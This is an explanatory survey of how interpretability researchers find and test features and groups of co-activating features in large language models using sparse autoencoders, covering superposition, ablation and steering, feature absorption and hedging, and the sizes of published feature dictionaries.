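# Feature ensembles in large language models: how groups of co-activating units are found, tested and used

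## Neurons, features and groups of features

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, rather than from rules written by programmers. Training doesn't explain how the finished model makes its predictions, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by breaking the network into parts that a person can understand and studying how the parts fit together.

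Researchers disagree about which parts of a language model to use as units of analysis. The obvious candidate is the neuron, the network's smallest computing unit. Since about 2023, many researchers have preferred features, which are weighted combinations of many neurons that each ideally stand for one concept. They also study groups of features that tend to be active together. The word "ensemble" fits both a single feature and a group of features, though they are different kinds of object.

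### Inside the network

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many interpretability studies, has 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and each token has its own.

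In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up whatever "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one unit in the intermediate layer of an MLP, whose output is a single number computed after a nonlinearity. (The simplest nonlinearity, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) Each neuron responds to a pattern in its input, and its output on a given token is called its activation. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

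Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, or about 459,000 in all. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of values at one layer. This list of 14,336 numbers is a point in a 14,336-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A direction in that space is a set of relative amounts, one for each neuron, some of which can be negative.

The residual stream also has an activation space, but its coordinates are not neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that a linear transformation could scramble these coordinates, and the weights that read them could be adjusted to undo the scrambling, without changing what the model computes. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons.

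### Neurons with several unrelated meanings

Some neurons seem to stand for a single concept, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so reading a model takes more than labelling its neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Towards Monosemanticity*. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text.

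Seeing that last neuron fire reveals very little, because any of four things could have set it off. Information about which one it was may still be spread across the layer's other neurons, and two hypotheses describe how.

### Concepts as directions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty.

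Elhage and colleagues write the general claim as a sum. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, with one more term for each further feature. A readable neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along a single axis. The network may need a very complicated computation to establish that a text is sarcastic, but the hypothesis requires only that it store the result linearly. One practical reason to expect linear storage is that a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step, while a concept stored nonlinearly would take several layers to recover.

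Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false on present evidence. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, and specifying a day's position on it takes two directions together. The weak version has many supporting cases but is nearly impossible to refute, because however many nonlinear features are found, some other feature could still be linear. The well-known word analogies also hold less consistently than their fame suggests. One set of embeddings scored 75% on the usual analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

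Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. The definition can determine the result. Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on records of the board game Othello, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling white stones from black, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "yours". The model did represent the board state linearly, but in terms that the researchers had not first thought of.

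### More concepts than dimensions

The idea that features are directions does not by itself explain why the same neuron fires on Korean and on citations. A space with n dimensions has room for n perpendicular directions, so a layer with 14,336 neurons could give each of 14,336 concepts its own neuron. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) extends this to features that the next layer must be able to read off linearly, whose number can also be exponential in the number of neurons.

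Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

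The pentagon represents five features as directions 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, but the two neighbouring directions read 0.31 and the two far ones read −0.81. These false readings are called interference. A nonlinearity can remove them by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only the active feature. This fails when two features that are not neighbours are active together. Each then reads 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, so the same nonlinearity removes both active features and keeps the inactive one. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Most concepts are sparse in this way; very little text is about San Francisco, for example.

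If a layer does hold more directions than neurons, most directions must draw on several neurons and most neurons must serve several directions, which is called polysemanticity. But polysemanticity can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common inputs that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) is about 0.8. If it fires for two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to about 0.7, so training would favour the mixed neuron. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their toy results apply to real networks.

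Still, the two hypotheses together suggested searching for the directions instead of labelling neurons. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a very large set, its dictionary. In late 2026, Cammarata challenged the case against single neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. Tigges and colleagues followed with measurements, but inneratom-ai (2026) has questioned how widely those measurements apply in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*.

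### An ensemble of neurons and an ensemble of features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs of three sizes on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest SAE, with about a million features, includes one for San Francisco. That feature is an ensemble of neurons, because the MLP neurons in all the earlier layers write to the residual stream and many of them can contribute to the San Francisco direction. A single neuron could rarely replace a feature. For 82% of a random sample of features from this SAE, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

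The same dictionary has a feature for transit infrastructure, including bridges, and another for popular tourist attractions. A travel article about the Golden Gate Bridge might well activate both, along with the San Francisco feature. If the three consistently activated together across many texts, they would be a feature group, an ensemble whose members are features.

A feature is a fixed direction, with one number for how strongly it is present. A group is a set of features, each with its own activation, so some can be on while others are off. For example, an article about Tower Bridge activates the bridge and tourism features but not the San Francisco feature. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formally describes the network as holding a set at the level of concepts and the sum of the members' directions at the level of vectors. One can always add a group's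 directions into a single direction, but this loses information, because a reading of 3 along the combined direction could come from three features at strength 1 or from one feature at strength 3.

Whether a concept appears as one feature or a group also depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle-sized one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. Features can also be related without being active together. The same study's maps of neighbouring features, where Alcatraz and the Presidio sit near the Golden Gate Bridge, show how closely the features' directions align. Co-activation instead means being active on the same token or in the same stretch of text. The San Francisco and tourism features could often be active together even if their directions were almost perpendicular.

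### Firing together and working together

The comparison with ensembles comes from neuroscience. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain represents things with cell assemblies, groups of nerve cells whose connections to each other strengthen when they repeatedly fire together. In his account, these stronger connections mean that when some cells in an assembly fire, the others tend to follow. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so activating together does not strengthen the connections between its units.

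Units in a model may co-activate for reasons other than cooperation. Two features can be active together because the text mentions two things, and later layers may use them for separate purposes. A unit that is active on almost every token will co-activate with almost every other unit. Units can also cooperate without ever being active on the same token. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons might process the numbers where they occur, and others might do the addition at the equals sign.

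Researchers test what a unit contributes by changing its value during a run, in two basic ways. Ablation sets a unit or a group to zero to see how the output changes. Steering sets it to a chosen value, often far above its normal range, to change the output on purpose. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) illustrates steering with a feature for cats. The SAE breaks the activation into features, the researcher turns up the cat feature, and the SAE rebuilds an altered activation that goes back into the model. The model's answer then shifts towards cats.

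Templeton and colleagues used ablation on a short passage in which John says he wants to be alone right now and the model must complete "John feels", which it does with "sad". The two features whose removal most affected that answer were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Ranking the features by how strongly they fired was less useful. After the researchers excluded features that fire at the start of any text, the feature for wanting to be alone still ranked first, followed by one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". The features active in this passage were therefore not equally important to the answer.

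Ablation shows whether the output depended on a unit in that run. Steering shows that the unit can change the output, but not that the model ordinarily uses the unit that way, because the unit might normally be inactive in that text. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a steering direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up other things that occur alongside the target. For example, a San Francisco direction estimated from travel writing would probably also include some tourism.

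Ablating units one at a time can also mislead, because units can compensate for one another. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions, correcting for how often each neuron is influential overall, and then tested these candidate groups by ablation. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers kept these six, removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, and measured how far the predictions moved from the model's normal ones, on a scale where zero means no change. With all six in place, the figure was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, removing a particular three raised it to 2.20, and removing all six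 raised it to 4.56. Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore have suggested that none of them mattered. Other groups lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the figure from 0.05 to 7.37.

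## How a sparse autoencoder learns features from neuron activity

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations alone, without a list of concepts to find. Whether the directions it learns match the concepts the language model represents depends heavily on which concepts occur together in the training text.

### From activations to features

Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and record the activation vector at one layer for each token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4.

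Next, researchers put the vectors on a standard scale. Templeton and colleagues multiplied every vector by the same constant, chosen so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues rescaled each vector separately to length 1, which discards differences in length between the tokens' vectors.

The SAE itself has two parts. For each feature i, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector x, adds a constant and applies a ReLU:

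fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The constant bᵢ, called the bias, is usually negative, which makes it a threshold. With a bias of −2, for example, the weighted sum must exceed 2 before the feature becomes active. The result fᵢ is zero for most features on most tokens.

The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation:

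x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vector c is the same for every token. A feature's direction dᵢ can differ from its encoder weights eᵢ, so the pattern of activity that switches the feature on can differ from the pattern it adds to the reconstruction.

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

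The first term is the squared error, which is the squared length of the difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second, known as an L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature, and the number λ sets how large that amount is. With λ at 5, Templeton and colleagues' SAEs had fewer than 300 active features on an average token, out of a million or more. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the squared error is directly tied to the language model's behaviour. The penalty reflects the researchers' assumption that few concepts are present at once.

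The penalty multiplies each activation fᵢ by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, so that training can't lower the penalty just by rescaling. If the penalty were only λ times the sum of the activations, training could halve every fᵢ and double the length of every dᵢ. The products fᵢdᵢ would stay the same, so the SAE would rebuild the same vectors with half the penalty. Repeating this would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making anything sparser. Including the length prevents this because the rescaling leaves fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ unchanged. Templeton and colleagues use this product to measure how active a feature is. Bricken and colleagues' earlier SAEs instead fixed every direction at length 1.

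### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows the encoder's strengths and weaknesses. Three features have directions of length 1 that point to twelve, four and eight o'clock, so any two are 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses these same directions as its weights, and all its biases are zero. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

When only the twelve o'clock feature is active, at strength 1, the three weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the encoder outputs 1, 0 and 0. These are the correct feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the input from them without error.

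Now suppose the twelve and four o'clock features are both active at strength 1. Their sum is a vector of length 1 pointing to two o'clock. The weighted sum for the twelve o'clock feature is 0.5, with 1 from its own direction and −0.5 from the other. The sum for the four o'clock feature is also 0.5, and the sum for the eight o'clock feature is −1, which the encoder sets to zero. The encoder activates the right two features, but each at half its strength. The rebuilt vector is therefore half as long as it should be, and the squared error is 0.5², or 0.25.

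Multiplying the weighted sums by a gain g and adding a bias b cannot correct this. For a feature active alone to read 1, g + b must equal 1. For each of two co-active features to read 1, 0.5g + b must equal 1. Both hold only if g is 0 and b is 1, which makes the encoder report every feature at strength 1 whatever the input. Doubling the weighted sums with no bias makes each paired feature read 1, but a lone feature then reads 2. If lone features and pairs are equally common and the bias stays at zero, the gain with the smallest squared error is 1.2, which reads lone features as 1.2 and paired ones as 0.6. Co-activation is hard for this encoder because the right correction for one feature depends on which others are present.

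The same example shows why the loss needs a penalty. If g and b are both two-thirds, the encoder reads the pair correctly as 1, 1 and 0, but it reads a lone feature as 1.33 and the two absent features as 0.33 each. The decoder still rebuilds the lone feature perfectly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The squared error is therefore zero in both cases, even though the second reading is wrong. Only the penalty counts against the wrong reading, because its activations add up to 2 when 1 would be enough.

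In a real activation space, the directions overlap far less than this, but a hundred or more features may be active on the same token, and the small disturbances add up.

### Rules for deciding which features are active

The ReLU with an L1 penalty was the standard design until about 2024. Later variants keep the same basic encoder and decoder, and most change the rule for which features stay active.

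| Variant | Features that stay active | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All those above zero | Squared error plus λ times total activation |
| TopK | The k highest on each token | Squared error |
| BatchTopK | The B × k highest in a batch of B tokens | Squared error |
| JumpReLU | All those above a threshold learned for each feature | Squared error plus λ times the number of active features |
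| Matryoshka | Depends on which rule above it uses | Squared error summed over several nested dictionaries |

The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features that are present, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose only one feature is present, with strength 1 and a direction of length 1. If the SAE estimates its strength as f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f is 1 − λ/2. When λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest at an estimate of 0.9, below the true strength of 1.

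Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe a second problem, with the ReLU itself. A feature's weighted sum is often slightly above zero when the feature is absent. Lowering the bias by 0.3 would remove a false reading of 0.2, but it would also reduce a true reading from 1 to 0.7. JumpReLU sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove the false reading and keep the true one at 1.

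The threshold is hard to learn. Training follows slopes, but the number of active features changes only in jumps, so a tiny move of the threshold usually changes nothing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate a slope from the readings within a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, their SAEs rebuilt activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same number of active features.

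TopK avoids shrinkage because it has no penalty, and it lets researchers set the number of active features directly. In large SAEs, many features stop activating altogether, up to 90% of them in some of Gao and colleagues' runs. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder weights as a copy of the decoder directions and adding a loss term that uses the inactive features to rebuild whatever the active ones missed. According to *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), TopK's features also depend on the random numbers that training starts from, while L1 training is more consistent but worse at combining accuracy with sparsity.

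A fixed k also gives every token the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets the number vary by keeping the highest readings across the whole batch, with an average of k per token. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with readings of 9, 8 and 7 and the other with 3, 1 and 1. TopK keeps 9, 8, 3 and 1, while BatchTopK keeps 9, 8, 7 and 3. After training, a single global threshold replaces selection across the batch, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the finished SAE is then a JumpReLU SAE whose features all share one threshold.

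None of these rules changes the weighted sum. In the clock-face example, TopK with k = 2 selects the right pair of features but still gives each a value of 0.5.

### Concepts that occur together

In the example so far, the right directions were already known, but training also has to find them. Co-occurrence makes this harder too, because an SAE can often lower its loss by learning something other than the separate concepts.

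The clearest case involves a general concept and a specific one that implies it, such as "starts with S" and "short". Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, each present at strength 1. Two separate features incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ. One feature that points along the sum of the two directions, which has length 1.41, rebuilds the same vector with a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty is therefore lower if the "short" feature also contributes "starts with S" and the general feature switches off for that word.

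*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption and demonstrates it with an SAE trained on four artificial features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one occurred only alongside another, more general feature, the SAE's general feature kept the right direction but stopped activating whenever the specific one was present, and the direction of its specific feature became the sum of both features' directions.

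The researchers then found the same effect in a real model. An SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a feature that activates on most words starting with S, but on "short" a feature for that specific word activates instead. The "short" feature's component along the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

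Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. It is hard to notice from examples of text that activate a feature, because those examples all fit the label. Absorption lowers the feature's sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Someone relying on a feature to detect deception, for example, would need to know about the cases it misses.

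A sparse autoencoder can also merge separate concepts into one feature just because they often occur together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of colours and shapes. One "red triangle" feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than "red" and "triangle" features active together, so the autoencoder may learn the combined feature even if the language model represents colour and shape separately.

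A large enough penalty can have the opposite effect, merging specific concepts into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also call this absorption, and in *HiPACE* they calculated when it happens under a penalty of λ per active feature. Suppose apple, banana and pear share a "fruit" direction, and each also has a distinctive part of length α. If k of them are present, replacing their k features with one "fruit" feature reduces the penalty by (k − 1)λ but loses the distinctive parts, which adds kα² to the squared error. The single feature therefore gives a lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With α at 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 when two fruits are present and 0.375 when three are, so concepts that appear in larger groups merge under a smaller penalty. In artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested.

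The squared error also distorts features, so removing the penalty would not solve the problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs that are too small to give every concept its own feature. In one of its artificial cases, a general concept is present alone in 30% of inputs and together with a specific one in 10%, and the SAE has room for a single feature. If that feature points exactly along the general concept, the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the specific concept lowers the error to 0.07, because reconstructing both concepts partly gives a smaller error than reconstructing one exactly. The feature then represents a mixture of the two. If the two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature instead tilts away from the concept that has no feature of its own.

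Researchers tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing training and measuring how far the old directions shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. The shift was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. Since a real model almost certainly has more concepts than any SAE has features, they expect nearly every feature to be slightly mixed. Larger dictionaries make absorption worse and smaller ones make hedging worse, so no size avoids both.

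The Matryoshka design changes the loss to reduce absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE of 65,536 features in which the first 2,048 must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. A later, more specific feature cannot cover "short" in place of a general feature among the first 2,048, because the smallest dictionary must reconstruct the activations without that later feature. On the first-letter test, the absorption rate fell to 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK with the same average of 40 active features. Training took about 50% longer, and reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance in the activations explained instead of 72%. But the innermost dictionary is itself a very small SAE, and the hedging study found that Matryoshka SAEs hedge more as a result. Adjusting the weight of each nested dictionary in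 the loss gives a better balance between absorption and hedging but eliminates neither.

Chen and colleagues studied how often features can occur together before an SAE fails to recover them. They assumed that each activation is a sum of a few features from an unknown set of n. They proved that their training method, which adjusts the biases to control how often each feature activates, recovers all n feature directions under certain conditions. One condition is that when one feature is present, the chance that any given other feature is also present must be well below 1/√n. They tested this limit on artificial data with 256 features, where 1/√n is 1/16, or about 6%. Recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that level.

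Real concepts easily break this condition. With a million features the limit would be 0.1%, but the Golden Gate Bridge must come up alongside San Francisco far more often than once in a thousand mentions. A specific concept that implies a general one co-occurs with it 100% of the time. The proof also assumes that features have random directions and are roughly equally common, and it covers a simplified version of the training method. Many of the features SAEs find in real models pass other tests, but the guarantee doesn't cover the concepts that most often appear together, which are also the ones likely to form feature groups.

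### New combinations and the one-pass encoder

An SAE's encoder computes all its readings in a single pass, but the features of each input can also be worked out step by step. In the clock-face example, the first pass read the two co-active features as 0.5 each and left half the vector unexplained. Encoding that remainder adds 0.25 to each reading, encoding the next remainder adds 0.125, and the readings approach 1. A lone feature leaves no remainder, so its reading stays at 1. Repeated encoding therefore gives correct readings in both cases, which no single choice of gain and bias could do.

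Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts because they encode in one pass. They distinguish storing a concept linearly from reading it off linearly. They estimate that if a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a method that solves for all the active concepts together needs about 920 dimensions, while reading each one off with a weighted sum needs about 20,000. A typical residual stream has around 4,000 dimensions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise suggests that an encoder that is little more than a weighted sum is too simple to find the solutions that step-by-step methods find.

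A one-pass encoder can make up for this by learning which concepts usually occur together, but that approach fails on new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts in two dimensions. The training data paired the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Since the first always appeared with the second, the encoder could use signs of the second as evidence for the first. The SAE failed on the missing pair, while a step-by-step method recovered all three concepts.

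In their larger experiments, however, the main problem was that the SAE's dictionary contained the wrong directions. When they kept a trained SAE's directions and replaced its encoder with a step-by-step method, the results barely improved. When they gave the same method the true directions, a classifier using its readings was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. More training data did not help the SAEs. Learning the directions with the step-by-step method worked well for a few hundred concepts, but at 5,000 it did little better than an SAE.

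There is less evidence from language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, simple classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy using features from the step-by-step method, 94.6% using TopK features and 95.6% using the raw activations. Neither these tasks nor any public benchmark reserves some combinations of concepts for testing, so whether SAEs fail on new combinations in real text remains untested.

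The main argument for keeping the single pass is speed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests in which an ordinary SAE's encoder was about 11,000 times faster than a common step-by-step method. Researchers have also tried designs that learn the directions and the steps together. One of them, MP-SAE, picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones did not, and captures general and specific concepts better. But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which reviews this work, finds that the benefit depends on the task and better reconstruction does not reliably bring more useful features.

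### Features that are active much of the time

Sparse training is based on the assumption that each concept is rare, yet SAEs also learn a small number of features that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAEs with 131,000 features, less than 0.06% of features were active on more than 10% of tokens. These frequently active features are hard to label, and some researchers have treated them as training faults and added penalties to remove them.

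In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features are faults produced by SAE training. They took the dense features of an SAE trained on activations from a layer near the end of Gemma 2 2B, removed the part of the activations that lies along those features' directions, and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training produced dense features, the new SAE should have developed its own, but it learned almost none. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still learned dense features. The dense features therefore reflect something in the language model's activations.

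Most of the densest features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Some dense features track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which helps predict almost any next token. Others, close to the output, raise or lower the chance of every word that starts with a particular letter. One pair affects how certain the model's next-word predictions are, and ablating it made them more certain.

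Some pairs of opposite features seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers steered with pairs like this one, the model's continuation often moved towards the topic the feature had marked in that text, and it matched topics from other texts much less clearly. Such a pair may mark the current topic, in which case no single label would fit it.

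Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features. Some of the rest may be noisy blends of several sparse features. Dense features are also active together so often that an SAE can reconstruct the activations equally well from different combinations of them. The directions it learns may therefore not be the ones the language model uses.

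## How large the feature catalogues are and what they miss

Researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary before training it, so the number depends on their budget as much as on the language model. Individual dictionaries have between tens of thousands and 34 million features. In the largest ones, many features never activate, and the rest mostly cover concepts common in the training text.

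### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The researchers counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving roughly 1.03 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million live features. The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones.

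Some of the "dead" features may just be rare. If a feature activates at random on one token in 20 million, there is a 61% chance that it never activates in a sample of 10 million tokens. The test can't distinguish such a feature from one that training has left useless.

### Choosing the size and the length of training

Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller training runs and extended to larger ones, to decide how long to train the largest dictionary. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so a fixed compute budget allows either a large dictionary with short training or a small one with long training. They tried many combinations and found the one with the lowest loss for each budget. That loss followed a power law, so every tenfold increase in the budget reduced it by about the same percentage.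 With 100 times the budget, one could train ten times as many features for ten times as many steps, but the best split put slightly more of the increase into features.

The loss is only a stand-in for what the researchers want, namely features that people can understand and that explain the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues also object to comparing dictionaries of different sizes by their error, because a larger dictionary has more ways to describe each vector and reaches a low error more easily. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling, and fitted a formula to the results for GPT-4. With 32 active features per token and n features in the dictionary, their formula works out as:

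share of variance unexplained ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

A million features leave about 36% of the variance unexplained, and 16 million leave about 30%. A billion would leave 25% if the formula still held at that size. The constant 0.20 means that no dictionary with 32 active features per token would get below 20%, however large. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that an SAE can't represent. Allowing more active features lowers the 20% floor only slowly, to about 18% with 128 per token.

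Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

It is less clear how much text a larger dictionary needs. In the GPT-4 runs, a tenfold larger dictionary needed about 4.5 times as many tokens before its error stopped falling. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each feature would end up with almost no examples to learn from. Templeton and colleagues expect the data needed to grow in proportion to the number of features, assuming that the SAE must see each concept a fixed number of times. The GPT-4 result and this expectation could both be right at current sizes if the average error stops falling before the rarest features have formed.

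### Dictionaries for other models

The largest GPT-4 dictionary has 16 million features for one layer, about half as many as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. But only 7% of them were dead by the same test, so it has more live features, about 15 million.

Other projects cover many layers with smaller dictionaries. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's open Gemma 2 models, including ones for every layer of the 2B and 9B versions. This took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Together, the SAEs have more than 30 million features, though no single one has more than about a million.

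*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 256 dictionaries trained on Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has SAEs at three places, plus a transcoder, a variant that reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. All four come in two sizes, 32,768 and 131,072 features, for a total of about 21 million features.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has two SAEs at each of three places, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 260,000, or more than 800,000 features per layer. The largest model has over 50 layers, so its SAEs of these two sizes have more than 40 million features in total. Four layers of each model also have SAEs with a million features for the residual stream.

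Anthropic's 2025 dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The largest version has 30 million features across all layers, with an average of 235 active on each token.

| Model | Total features | What the total covers | Live features in the largest single dictionary |
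|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | One dictionary, one layer | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | One dictionary, one layer | About 15 million |
| Gemma 2 | Over 30 million | More than 400 dictionaries, many layers | At most 1 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 21 million | 256 dictionaries, all layers | At most 131,072 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | One dictionary, all layers | At most 30 million |
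| Gemma 3 27B | Over 40 million | SAEs of two sizes at three places in every layer | At most 1 million |

Where the table says "at most", the figure is the full size of the dictionary, including any dead features. He and colleagues aimed for about 10% inactive features, but they tested on only 100,000 tokens, so their percentage isn't comparable with those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

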